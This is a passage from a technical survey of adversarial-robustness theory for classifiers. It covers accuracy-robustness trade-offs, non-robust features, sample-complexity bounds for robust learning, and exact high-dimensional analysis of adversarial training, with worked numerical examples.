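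Standard training gives all the faint features equal weight, by symmetry, so they act as a single pooled feature z, their sum divided by √d. With η = 4/√d, z has mean 4y and standard deviation 1. If the classifier gave z less weight than x₁, z would often not offset the error when x₁ was wrong, and the average loss would be at least 0.016(1 − p). A classifier that ignores x₁ has an average loss below 0.0004, which is smaller than that bound for every p up to 0.975. For these p, z therefore gets at least as much weight as x₁ and determines nearly every answer. The attack moves the mean of z to −4y, which makes nearly every answer wrong.

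In adversarial training, a faint feature with weight wᵢ > 0 raises the average score by ηwᵢ, but the attacker can lower it by εwᵢ. When ε = 2η, the feature lowers the average score under attack by ηwᵢ and also adds noise, so the best weight is zero. (The printed proof has a sign error at this step, but the conclusion holds.) Adversarial training therefore has the same effect here as soft-thresholding.

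The result already assumes unlimited data, so collecting more would not lead standard training to the robust classifier. The result also suggests why attacks transfer, meaning that an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Two classifiers trained on separate samples from this distribution would both rely on the faint features. Shifting each of these features by −2ηy defeats both classifiers, because the shift depends on the label and not on either classifier's exact weights.

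Tsipras and colleagues tested the mechanism with a linear classifier that told handwritten 5s from 7s in MNIST, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. Standard training put weight on pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training dropped pixels below a certain correlation. On the training images, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 98.4% to 94.1% and raised robust accuracy from 13.7% to 76.1%. The training figures are safer to use because the paper's table lists a robust accuracy above the standard accuracy for the test images, which is impossible. Standard training on only a few strongly correlated pixels gave better robustness than adversarial training. These results fit the theory well, though a linear classifier on individual pixels is about as close to the theoretical model as real data can get.

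### The attacker's norm and the shape of the noise

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) generalized the distinction between strong and faint features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if that average stays positive when the attacker makes y·f(x) as small as the budget allows. A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can make that average negative. In the example above, x₁ has an average y·f(x) of 0.90 on clean data and 0.84 under attack. The rescaled mean of the faint features is more useful on clean data, at 0.95, but falls to −0.95 under attack.

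Ilyas and colleagues used image experiments to argue that real networks rely on features that raise accuracy but fail under attack. Cagnetta and colleagues describe a way to look for these features in very wide networks, whose predictions approach those of a simpler method called a kernel machine. The technique splits the prediction into a sum of functions and measures how useful and robust each one is. On standard image tasks, some functions were useful but non-robust, and these looked like random patterns to people. But non-robust features need not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite perturbations that Preetum Nakkiran designed not to transfer between models, and from which a new model could not learn a good classifier.

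Ilyas and colleagues return to two Gaussians with means ±μ and a shared covariance Σ to explain where non-robust features come from. They fit the mean and covariance by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the data most probable, and then classify by the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ. With unlimited clean data, this is the Bayes classifier. The natural distance for such data measures a change relative to the noise in its direction, so a small Euclidean step is a large change where the noise is small. An attacker limited only by ℓ2 distance can step equally far in any direction, and can exploit this difference by choosing directions with little noise.

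Their first theorem considers an attacker who can make any change but pays a penalty proportional to C times its squared length. (The printed statement has the length itself, but the proof uses the square.) If the noise has variances s₁, …, s_d along its main axes and C exceeds every 1/sᵢ, the attack adds

Σᵢ [ (Csᵢ/(Csᵢ − 1))² − 1 ]

to the loss, up to a constant factor. For a fixed total variance the sum is smallest when all the variances are equal. With C = 4 and variances of 1 and 1, it is 1.56. With variances of 1.5 and 0.5 it is 3.44, of which the low-noise direction contributes 3.

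Ilyas and colleagues say that vulnerability arises exactly from the mismatch between the two distances, which is a little too strong. Even when the distances match, the attack adds 1.56 to the loss, so the mismatch explains only the increase beyond that. The loss also measures how well a Gaussian fits the data, not classification error. The mean μ doesn't appear in the formula, and the attacker pushes each point away from the centre of its own class, not towards the other class. The result therefore supports a claim about classification only indirectly.

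Their second theorem is about robust fitting, in which the attacker first moves the data to make them as improbable as possible. The fitted mean stays at μ. For small budgets, a noise variance s becomes

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where λ falls as the budget grows. Every variance increases, but the small ones increase by a much larger factor, so the fitted covariance moves towards a multiple of the identity matrix. The classifier then treats the low-noise directions as less reliable than they are on clean data.

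The earlier example of a trade-off under ℓ2 attacks has one strong coordinate and one faint coordinate with very little noise. Robust fitting raises the strong coordinate's variance by 3%, from 1 to 1.03, and the faint coordinate's variance almost ninefold, from 0.0025 to 0.022.

| Classifier | Ratio of weights | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 1 : 40 | 98.7% | 67.2% |
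| Robust maximum likelihood | 1 : 4.6 | 92.3% | 83.2% |
| Optimal robust | 1 : 2.7 | 89.5% | 83.5% |

Robust fitting comes within 0.3 points of the best possible robust accuracy here, even though it minimises a different loss. (The formula limits the average squared length of the attack instead of the length of each change, a difference that disappears in high dimension but not with two coordinates.)

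A third theorem concerns the classifier's gradient, the direction in which changing the input alters the score fastest. Researchers had noticed that the gradients of robustly trained image models look more meaningful to people. In the Gaussian model, the gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ, which can be far from the direction of the line between the class means. With variances of 1 and 0.0025, the angle between the two directions can reach 84 degrees, depending on μ, but with the robustly fitted variances it can reach only 73 degrees.

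Bhagoji and colleagues independently reached the same idea in the same year, when they found a mismatch between spherical noise and an ℓ∞ budget. Their result is firmer support because it is exact for classification error. Both papers conclude that a feature's robustness depends on the norm and the budget as well as the data. People choose the norm and the budget, usually because they want the classifier to ignore changes that a person would ignore, and a feature that is fragile under one choice may be safe under another.

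### The objection that the conflict is built in

In the Tsipras model with p below 1, the sign of x₁ is sometimes wrong and the attacker can erase the signal in every other feature. No classifier can therefore be both highly accurate and robust, so the conflict is built into the model's assumptions. At p = 1 the conflict vanishes, because the sign of x₁ is always right and an attacker with a budget below 1 cannot flip it. The bound δp/(1 − p) then no longer limits robust accuracy.

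Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, rejects this account for image classification because humans appear to classify images robustly, so a robust classifier must exist. The paper proposes instead that robust classifiers have to be more complex than merely accurate ones.

In the first of two constructions, each of n features equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. If n = 40,000, the sum of the features has mean 800y and a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign is right more than 99.99% of the time. The attacker can shift the sum by 20,000, which is enough to reverse its sign. But rounding every feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding them undoes the attack, so the robust accuracy equals the standard accuracy.

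No linear classifier can do this. A classifier that adds up k features stays correct under attack only if more than three quarters of them agree with the label. With k = 1, its standard and robust accuracy are both 51%. With k = 5, its standard accuracy rises to 51.9% but its robust accuracy falls to 20%. Nakkiran proves that such a trade-off holds for every classifier that adds up a subset of the features. Someone who tried only linear classifiers would see accuracy and robustness conflict, and might wrongly attribute the conflict to the data.

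Nakkiran concedes that rounding is a trivial fix, so the second construction makes the robust classifier as hard to compute as possible. The input contains a string z of n random bits, and the label is g(z). No algorithm can predict g(z) noticeably better than chance unless its running time is exponential in n. The input also contains a number that reveals the label but is small enough for the attacker to erase. A classifier that reads this number has perfect standard accuracy. A robust classifier has to compute g from z, which is possible but takes exponential time. Nakkiran admits that such a hard function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests a milder version in which g only has to be too hard for neural networks of a given size.

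Tsipras and colleagues had already answered the appeal to human vision by noting that people are less accurate than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. If so, human vision is evidence that a robust but imperfect classifier exists, like one that uses only x₁. They add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current models may get their accuracy from non-robust features, in which case robust training would lower it.

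The first reply defends the assumption that p is below 1. The second is a weaker claim that doesn't need the theorem and that Nakkiran could accept. Ilyas and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the earlier paper, support the weaker claim with an example. In their two-dimensional dataset, one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but training with any standard loss finds a different one that is accurate but fragile. Non-robust features can therefore make a trained model vulnerable even when a robust model would be just as accurate.

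Each side's construction proves only that such a distribution is possible, so neither is evidence about images. The constructions do have different implications for larger models. If images resemble the Tsipras model with p well below 1, no classifier, however large, can avoid the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If they resemble Nakkiran's constructions, a rich enough class of classifiers contains one that avoids it, although training might not find it.

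## How many training samples robustness needs

The optimal robust classifier depends on the mean and covariance of the classes, which a learner has to estimate from data. Schmidt and colleagues compared the number of training samples a learner needs to classify well under attack with the number it needs to classify clean data well.

In their low-noise scaling, where the mean has length √d and σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), they proved for ℓ∞ attacks that:

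- one training sample is enough, with high probability, for a standard error of at most 1%;
- about ε²√d samples are enough for a robust error of at most 1%, for budgets ε up to 1/4;
- with fewer than order ε²√d / log d samples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 50%, if σ is of order d^(1/4) and the coordinates of the mean come from a standard normal distribution.

A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 50%, so in the last case the training data provide almost no protection against an attacker. For a fixed ε, the number of samples needed for robustness grows roughly like √d, while one sample is still enough for standard accuracy.

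### Why noisy weights help the attacker

The learner in the first two results multiplies each training input by its label and averages the products to get the weights w = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. Each yᵢxᵢ equals μ plus noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate, so averaging n of them reduces the noise in each weight to a standard deviation of σ/√n.

Suppose every coordinate of μ is 1. The noise hardly affects the average score w·μ, because positive and negative errors cancel over the d coordinates, and w·μ stays close to d even when n = 1. But the attacker lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, which adds up absolute values, so there the errors don't cancel. With few samples a typical weight is mostly noise, and its average size is about 0.8σ/√n, because a normal variable is on average 0.8 standard deviations from its mean. The attack then removes about 0.8εσd/√n from a score of about d. The average score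 stays positive only if

n > 0.64 ε²σ².

With σ = c·d^(1/4) this becomes 0.64c²ε²√d, which has the same form as the bound in the theorem. The score varies from input to input with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, which for n = 1 is about c² times the average score. If c is small, errors on clean data are therefore rare even after one training sample.

The earlier example, with d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25, shows how quickly averaging removes the problem.

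| Samples | Noise in each weight | Share of average score the attack removes | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 102% | 99.996% | 47% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 73% | above 99.999% | 93% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 61% | above 99.999% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 54% | above 99.999% | 99.97% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 25% | above 99.999% | above 99.999% |

After training on one sample, the classifier is almost perfect on clean data, but its accuracy under attack is typically 47%, slightly worse than a coin flip. Depending on the training sample, accuracy under attack usually lies between about 40% and 55%. With three more samples, the classifier is accurate under attack too.

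### The lower bound

The lower bound has to cover every learner, including those that use nonlinear classifiers or unlimited computing time. Its proof uses the same kind of fixed shift as the earlier derivation of the optimal robust classifier, but here the attacker cancels the learner's estimate of the mean instead of the mean itself.

Before seeing any data, the learner knows only that each coordinate of μ comes from a standard normal distribution. The average of the labelled inputs, z̄, is a noisy measurement of μ. By Bayes' rule, the learner's best estimate is

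μ̂ = n/(n + σ²) · z̄.

Given the training samples, a new input is normally distributed around μ̂ if its label is +1 and around −μ̂ if its label is −1. The covariance is the same for both labels and combines the noise with the remaining uncertainty about μ.

If no coordinate of μ̂ is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract μ̂ from every +1 input and add it to every −1 input. Both distributions are then identical and centred on zero. The learner cannot infer the label from an attacked input, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average.

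The coordinates of μ̂ are normal with standard deviation √(n/(n + σ²)), or about √n/σ when n is small, and the largest of the d coordinates is usually about √(2 log d) standard deviations from zero. The attacker can therefore erase all of μ̂ when n is below about ε²σ²/(2 log d). Schmidt and colleagues use 8 in place of 2 so that the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/d. Substituting σ² = c²√d gives a bound of order ε²√d / log d.

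The shift depends only on the training data, so it works against every learner trained on that data. This is another simple model of why attacks transfer between classifiers. The attacker also doesn't need to tailor changes to individual inputs. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the same bound holds if the class means at test time differ from those in training by up to ε per coordinate.

The bound holds on average over random means, so a learner with prior information about μ can do better. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that real image classifiers could do better than the bound because a network's architecture can build in knowledge about images, or because real images may have less noise than the model assumes.

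### The best learner for this problem

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of log d. Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the lowest robust error any learner can reach after n samples, assuming the same kind of random mean. Their calculation also counts errors that occur when the attack brings the two predicted distributions close together without making them identical.

After training, the problem becomes an ordinary mixture with means ±μ̂, so by the results for known means, the optimal learner soft-thresholds μ̂ at ε and uses the result as its weights. For large d, the best achievable robust error falls from nearly 50% to nearly zero around n = ε²σ²/log d. The lower bound therefore has the right order, and plain averaging uses more samples than necessary by a factor of order log d. Soft-thresholding needs fewer samples because it keeps only the coordinates where the estimated signal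 is too large for the attacker to erase, instead of all d noisy weights.

In the example with d = 10,000 and one training example, μ̂ is yx/26, so thresholding μ̂ at 0.25 means thresholding yx at 6.5. This keeps about a fifth of the coordinates. Robust accuracy rises from 47% to about 85%, while standard accuracy falls only from 99.996% to 99.7%. Most of the robust errors after one sample therefore came from the averaging method and were avoidable with the same data.

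### How large the gap is in practice

The colour images in CIFAR-10 have 3,072 dimensions, so √d is only about 55, and ε²√d is about 3.5 when ε = 0.25. Whether the theorem implies a gap at these values depends on its constants, which the main statement does not specify.

The constants in the proofs are too loose to settle this. The upper bound is 64ε²√d samples and requires σ to be at most d^(1/4)/32. In the example above, the bound gives 400 samples, although four are enough, and σ = 5 is 16 times the largest value the theorem allows. The lower bound for that example is 0.02 samples, so it rules nothing out. If ε = 0.25 and σ is the largest value for which the proofs guarantee 1% standard error from one sample, the lower bound first exceeds one sample when d is about 140 billion. The theorems prove that the gap grows with d, but they don't give its size for data with as many dimensions as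 real images.

The gap also depends on how easy the standard task is. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, restated the result for noisier mixtures, in which reasonable standard accuracy takes n₀ samples instead of one. Robust accuracy then takes about

ε²√(d/n₀)

times as many, ignoring constants and logarithms. With d = 3,072 and ε = 0.25, this factor is already down to 1 when n₀ = 12. Image classifiers usually need thousands of examples to do well on clean images. Schmidt and colleagues did find in experiments that robust image classification takes many more images than standard classification, but this formula would not predict a large factor there.

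Carmon and colleagues also proved that the extra samples don't need labels. A classifier trained on n₀ labelled samples can label the others accurately enough for a second classifier, built from their average, to have a robust error below 0.1%.

### Binary features

Schmidt and colleagues built a second model to show that two datasets can be equally easy to learn without an attacker but differ greatly in difficulty with one. This Bernoulli model generalises Nakkiran's first construction. Each class has a sign pattern that the learner has to discover, and one class's pattern is the reverse of the other's. Each coordinate of a sample is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of the sample's class with probability 1/2 + τ. Nakkiran sets this probability to 0.51.

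If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one sample is again enough for a standard error of 1%, but linear classifiers need many more samples under attack. Schmidt and colleagues prove that with fewer than order ε²d/log d samples, a learned linear classifier has a robust error close to 50%. Linear classifiers can only withstand budgets of about the size of τ. When ε exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, even with unlimited data. With ε limited to about τ, and τ about d^(−1/4), the bound is of order √d/log d, as in the Gaussian model.

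But rounding undoes any attack with a budget below 1, as in Nakkiran's construction, so a classifier that rounds each input before applying weights learned from one sample needs no extra data to resist these attacks.

For example, let d = 10,000, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1.

| Classifier | Samples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 99.998% | about 0% |
| Linear | 9 | above 99.999% | 99% |
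| Rounding, then linear | 1 | 99.998% | 99.998% |

After training on one sample, 60% of the linear classifier's weights have the right sign. All the weights together give an average score of 400, but the attack removes 1,000. If every sign were right, the average score would be 2,000 and the classifier would survive the attack.

Rounding works because the learner knows that only +1 and −1 can occur, so any other value must come from the attacker. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that MNIST is unusually easy to defend for the same reason, since its pixels are mostly black or white. In the Gaussian model every value is possible, so the learner can't use rounding this way, and the lower bound on sample size also covers nonlinear classifiers.

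### Excess risk and the separation left after the attack

Dan and colleagues dropped the low-noise assumption and allowed any covariance and any norm for the attack. They measured learning by excess robust risk, the difference between the learned classifier's robust error and the lowest possible one. Their main quantity is the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, r, the distance between the two class means after the best fixed shift s\*, measured in units of the noise:

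r = 2D(μ − s\*).

The lowest possible robust error is Φ(−r/2). Without an attack, r is 2D(μ), the usual measure of how well separated two Gaussians are.

Their learner estimates the mean and covariance, finds the best shift for the estimated mixture, and uses the Bayes classifier for the shifted estimates. Its excess robust risk is of order

exp(−r²/8) · d/n,

up to a factor of r. The factor d/n arises because the estimates are off by about √(d/n), and the optimal weights maximise the argument of Φ in the formula for robust accuracy. Near a maximum, a small error in the weights lowers the value only by the square of that error. The factor exp(−r²/8) comes from the slope of Φ at r/2, which determines how much a lower argument reduces accuracy.

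Dan and colleagues also proved that no learner can have a much better guarantee for all mixtures with the same r. The fixed shift s\* turns the data into an ordinary mixture with separation r, so a learner's excess robust risk on the original data is at least its excess standard risk on the shifted data. Every ordinary mixture with separation r arises this way from some original mixture, so robust learning is at least as hard as standard learning with separation r. The upper bound nearly matches this lower bound, so robust learning is hardly any harder than standard learning with that separation.

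In these terms, an attack increases the number of samples needed because it brings the classes closer together. Since r²/8 equals D(μ − s\*)²/2, the ratio of samples needed for equal excess risk is approximately

exp( [D(μ)² − D(μ − s\*)²] / 2 ).

(The preprint has the two terms in the opposite order, which would make robust learning the easier task.) Suppose the noise is spherical with σ = 1, the mean has length 3 and the ℓ2 budget is 1. The attack reduces the length of the mean from 3 to 2, so the ratio is exp((9 − 4)/2), or about 12. This figure can be checked directly here, because the same weights are optimal with and without an attack, and errors in estimating them lower the argument of Φ by the same amount in both cases. Φ is about 12 times steeper at 2 than at 3, so these errors reduce accuracy about 12 times as much under attack.

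For ℓ2 attacks on spherical clouds with σ = 1, the ratio is exp(ε‖μ‖₂ − ε²/2). With ‖μ‖₂ = 3 and ε = 0.1, it is 1.3. With ‖μ‖₂ = 10 and ε = 1, it is about 13,000, but the lowest standard and robust errors are then both below 10⁻¹⁸, too small for anyone to measure the difference. Dan and colleagues prove that the ratio can grow polynomially or even exponentially with d, but only if the mean also grows longer, so the very large ratios occur where errors are extremely rare.

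They also criticise plain averaging because, for spherical clouds, it approaches the Bayes classifier as the data grow, even where the optimal robust classifier is different. One of their simulations uses d = 50, ε = 0.1 and a mean of 1.1 in one coordinate and 0.1 in the other 49. Even with unlimited data, averaging gives a robust accuracy of 80%, while the optimal robust classifier reaches 84%. In some mixtures, more data even lowers the standard accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers.

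### Which comparison to make

Whether robustness needs more data depends on what counts as equally good performance with and without an attacker. The previous example, with ‖μ‖₂ = 3, ε = 1 and σ = 1, gives three different answers when d = 100 and the learner estimates μ by averaging.

| Goal | Samples for standard classification | Samples for robust classification | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of 5% | 5 | 39 | 8 |
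| Error within 0.01 percentage points of the lowest possible | 750 | 9,000 | 12 |
| Error at most 1.1 times the lowest possible | 560 | 400 | 0.7 |

In the last row, robustness takes fewer samples. The lowest possible error is 0.13% on clean data and 2.3% under attack, so an excess error of a tenth of that minimum is a much looser target in the robust case. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) make a related point in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*. In the rates of Dan and colleagues, excess risk is roughly the lowest possible error times d/n, so the gap between robust and standard learning reflects the ratio of the two lowest errors and gives little evidence about whether finding a good robust classifier is hard in itself.

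Comparing the sample sizes needed to reach a fixed error target, as in the first row, is closest to what someone building a classifier wants to know. Schmidt and colleagues make this comparison, and it is fair in their setting because the lowest achievable standard and robust errors are both practically zero. In other settings, a target can be impossible to meet. In the example above, no amount of data brings the robust error down to 2%. A claim that robustness needs more data should therefore include the lowest achievable robust error.

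The two sets of theorems also concern different stages of learning. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, the √d gap appears when n is far smaller than d, as in the example with four samples and 10,000 dimensions. Dan and colleagues' learner inverts an estimated covariance matrix, which requires more samples than dimensions, and their rates describe how fast the last of the excess error disappears. So the d/n rate doesn't contradict the √d gap.

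Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far a classifier's robust error under ℓ2 attacks exceeds a different benchmark, the lowest possible *standard* error. Instead of Gaussian classes, they assume that the probability of each label changes smoothly with the input, and they limit how many inputs have nearly even odds. The best achievable worst-case excess is of the order of a sum of two terms. The first depends on the sample size and is the same as without an attacker. The second depends on the attack budget and doesn't shrink with more data, because even a classifier that knows the distribution exactly has inputs near its boundary that an attacker can push across.

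In a simple two-dimensional case, the sum is of order n^(−1/2) + ε. This assumes that label probabilities change at a bounded rate and that the share of inputs within t of even odds is at most proportional to t. With ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the data term n^(−1/2) falls below the attack term ε after about 10,000 samples, and more data hardly helps after that. The attack makes robust error higher than standard error on this benchmark, and no dataset can remove the difference.

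### Well-separated classes

Schmidt and colleagues left open whether the gap could be larger than √d. For linear classifiers, it can't be much larger than d. Dobriban and colleagues prove that a linear classifier's robust error on n training samples differs from its true robust error by at most order √(d/n), for all linear classifiers at once. Choosing the classifier with the lowest robust training error therefore works well once n is large compared with d. A 2018 result by Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal also supports this limit, showing that linear classifiers have VC dimension d + 1 with or without an attacker. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way, and it determines how much data the class needs in the worst case.

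The theory was much less complete for general classes of classifiers. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022) describes a potentially infinite gap between the upper and lower bounds on sample complexity known at the time.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a gap of order d for linear classifiers. Because Gaussian clouds always overlap a little, the researchers instead studied data for which some linear classifier has a robust error of exactly zero. On clean data, the difficulty of such a problem depends on its margin, the Euclidean distance from the best boundary to the nearest data point. If ρ is the diameter of the data divided by the margin, the maximum-margin classifier, which picks the boundary with the largest margin, has an expected standard error of at most order ρ²/n, a bound in which the dimension doesn't appear.

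Under attack, the number of samples needed can grow with the dimension d. For any ρ above 20, any method of learning linear classifiers and any n, Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct a distribution with a ratio of at most ρ on which the method's expected robust error is at least of order d/n. The lowest possible standard and robust errors are both zero on this distribution, so a difference between them can't explain the gap between standard and robust learning.

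In the hard distributions, the attack budget is just small enough for one linear classifier to be perfectly robust. Tilting that classifier slightly lets the attacker push some points across its boundary. To find the right tilt in all d dimensions, a learner needs rare points near the edges of the classes, and the number it needs grows with d. Any boundary between the classes is good enough for clean data, so the learner doesn't need those points there.

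The problem becomes much easier if a gap remains between the classes even after every point is replaced by the full set of inputs the attacker can turn it into. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyse a version of the perceptron, an algorithm for learning linear classifiers, for this case. It goes through the training examples one at a time and applies the attack that is most damaging under the current weights. If the weights misclassify the attacked input, the algorithm multiplies that input by its label and adds the result to the weights. The expected robust error is at most of order ρ_ε²/n, where ρ_ε is the diameter of the enlarged classes divided by the remaining margin.

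This bound has the same form as the one for clean data, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe it as independent of the dimension d. However, an ℓ∞ attack can move a point a Euclidean distance of ε√d, so the diameter of the enlarged classes grows at least as fast as √d when ε is fixed. For these attacks, the bound is independent of d only if the margin grows at the same rate or ε shrinks like 1/√d.

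## Predicting the exact error of adversarial training in high dimension

The sample-size results so far are bounds with loose or unstated constants, so they are little use for predicting the accuracy from a given training set. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, and also Taheri and colleagues, derived that accuracy exactly for adversarial training of a linear model in the proportional limit, where n and d grow with α = n/d held fixed. Unless stated otherwise, the clouds below are spherical with σ = 1.

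### Why three numbers are enough

On such data, the earlier formula for a linear classifier becomes

robust accuracy = Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖_dual) / ‖w‖₂ ).

The error depends on the d weights only through the overlap w·μ, the length ‖w‖₂ and the dual norm ‖w‖_dual. All three depend on the random training data, but in the proportional limit, after suitable scaling, each converges to a fixed value.

Plain averaging is the easiest case to check. Its weights are μ plus noise of variance 1/n in each coordinate. The noise cancels in the overlap, which tends to ‖μ‖₂², but it adds d/n = 1/α to the squared length. The standard accuracy is therefore

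Φ( ‖μ‖₂² / √(‖μ‖₂² + 1/α) ).

With ‖μ‖₂ = 1 and α = 2, the accuracy is 79.3%, whether d is 400 or four million. If d stayed fixed while n grew, the term 1/α would shrink to zero. Here it remains because the number of weights grows at the same rate as n, even though each weight becomes more accurate.

Adversarial training has no such formula for w, so its three numbers are harder to find.

### From a random matrix to a few equations

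Each labelled input yᵢxᵢ equals μ + zᵢ, where zᵢ is a vector of d independent standard normal variables. By the closed form for linear models, adversarial training minimises the average of ℓ(w·μ + zᵢ·w − ε‖w‖_dual). This is hard to analyse because the n × d matrix Z, with rows zᵢ, appears inside a nonlinear loss. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi remove Z in four steps.

**Step 1: take the matrix out of the loss.** They introduce a new variable vᵢ for each score and a multiplier uᵢ that forces vᵢ to equal the score:

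min over w, v, max over u: (1/n) Σᵢ [ uᵢ(w·μ + zᵢ·w − vᵢ) + ℓ(vᵢ − ε‖w‖_dual) ].

If any vᵢ differs from its score, maximising over uᵢ makes the total infinite, so the minimum is unchanged. Turning the minimisation into a min-max problem helps because the random matrix now appears only in the term u·Zw, which is linear in u and in w.

**Step 2: replace the matrix with two vectors.** The convex Gaussian min-max theorem allows the replacement of u·Zw with

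‖w‖₂ (g·u) + ‖u‖₂ (h·w),

where g is a vector of n independent standard normal variables and h is a vector of d more. With d = 400 and n = 800, this replaces 320,000 random numbers with 1,200. The theorem extends an inequality that Yehoram Gordon proved in 1988, which bounds the value of the original problem from one side. The problem is convex in w and v and concave in u, so the minimum and maximum can trade places, which gives the bound from the other side. In the limit, the two problems have the same optimal value, and their solutions have the same overlap, length and dual norm.

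The third step reduces the problem to scalars. Once the overlap, length and dual norm are fixed, the remaining sums over n examples and d coordinates are averages of many nearly independent terms, so their expectations can replace them. This leaves a min-max problem in six scalar variables for a general norm, or three for ℓ2 attacks. The problem is convex in the variables being minimised and concave in those being maximised, so a computer can solve it quickly.

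**Step 4** substitutes the three numbers from the solution into the accuracy formula. Setting ε = 0 in that formula gives standard accuracy, and setting ε to any other test budget gives the accuracy under that budget.

For ℓ2 attacks, only the length of μ matters, because rotating the data does not change the error. Other norms depend on the choice of coordinate axes, so the distribution of the entries of μ also enters the equations.

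### When the training set is robustly separable

The behaviour of adversarial training depends on whether the training set is robustly separable, meaning that some linear classifier labels every training point correctly under every allowed change. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove that there is a sharp threshold α\* below which the data are almost surely robustly separable in the limit, and above which they almost surely are not.

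For ℓ2 attacks, the two-vector replacement leads to the threshold in a few lines. Let w have length 1, and let r be its overlap with the unit vector along μ. After the replacement, example i misses the required margin by ε − r‖μ‖₂ + gᵢ, if that is positive. The squares of these shortfalls add up to about n·E[(ε − r‖μ‖₂ + g)₊²], where g is standard normal and (·)₊ turns negative values into zero. The part of w perpendicular to μ can be pointed along h to make up for shortfalls with a total square of about d(1 − r²). The data are therefore robustly separable if this is enough for some r, so

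α\* = max over r of (1 − r²) / E[(ε − r‖μ‖₂ + g)₊²].

This is Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's formula in a different variable. (Their proof works with an equivalent convex problem, and their theorem for general norms prints a minimum where its worked examples correctly use a maximum.)

| Length of μ | ℓ2 budget ε | Threshold α\* | Best overlap r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.70 | 0.61 |
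| 1 | 0.5 | 1.51 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

With no signal and no attacker, the best r is 0 and E[g₊²] = 1/2, which gives α\* = 2. This agrees with the classical result that a hyperplane can usually separate randomly labelled points until there are about twice as many points as dimensions. A signal makes separation easier and an attacker makes it harder.

In the last row the attacker can cancel the whole mean, so no classifier has robust accuracy above 50% on fresh data. But with fewer than 0.72d training examples, some linear classifier still withstands every attack on the training set, so perfect robust accuracy in training is not evidence of robustness in this case.

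Above the threshold, the adversarial loss has a finite minimiser. Below it there is none, because multiplying a robustly separating w by a larger and larger constant drives the loss towards zero. Gradient descent then lets w grow forever, but its direction converges to that of the maximum-margin solution, which

minimises ‖w‖₂ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖_dual ≥ 1 for every i.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi derive this result from earlier ones on gradient descent. They list the hinge loss max(0, 1 − t) among the losses the result covers, but gradient descent on that loss can stop as soon as every example meets its constraint. Adding a very small multiple of ‖w‖₂² to the loss (a ridge penalty) restores the result.

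### ℓ2 training and standard accuracy

The next table gives solutions of the equations for the hinge loss with α = 2, ‖μ‖₂ = 1 and normally distributed entries of μ. The ℓ2 budget is ε, and the ℓ∞ budget is ε√d.

| Training budget | Standard accuracy, ℓ2 training | Standard accuracy, ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| 0.2 | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| 0.4 | 74.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.6 | 76.6% | 73.9% |
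| 0.8 | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| 1.0 | 78.8% | 74.7% |
| 1.3 | no classifier (w = 0) | 73.5% |
| 1.5 | no classifier (w = 0) | 72.3% |

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi compared such curves with the results of gradient descent on simulated data, using the same kind of mean, d = 400 and 100 trials per point, and the two matched almost perfectly.

With α = 2, the data are robustly separable for ℓ2 budgets up to 0.33, and adversarial training in that range does not change standard accuracy. Let m be the smallest score of any training example when w has length 1. To meet the constraints, w needs a length of at least 1/(m − ε), so the shortest solution always points in the direction with the largest m, and increasing ε only makes w longer.

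Beyond 0.33 the accuracy rises. The reason lies in how evenly training uses the examples. Let pᵢ be the steepness of the loss at example i after the attack, which determines how hard that example pulls on w. For ℓ2 attacks, the scalar equations imply that the trained classifier is exactly as accurate as plain averaging with

n_eff = n · (mean of p)² / (mean of p²)

examples. If all the pᵢ are equal, n_eff = n. If a few examples do most of the pulling, n_eff is much smaller.

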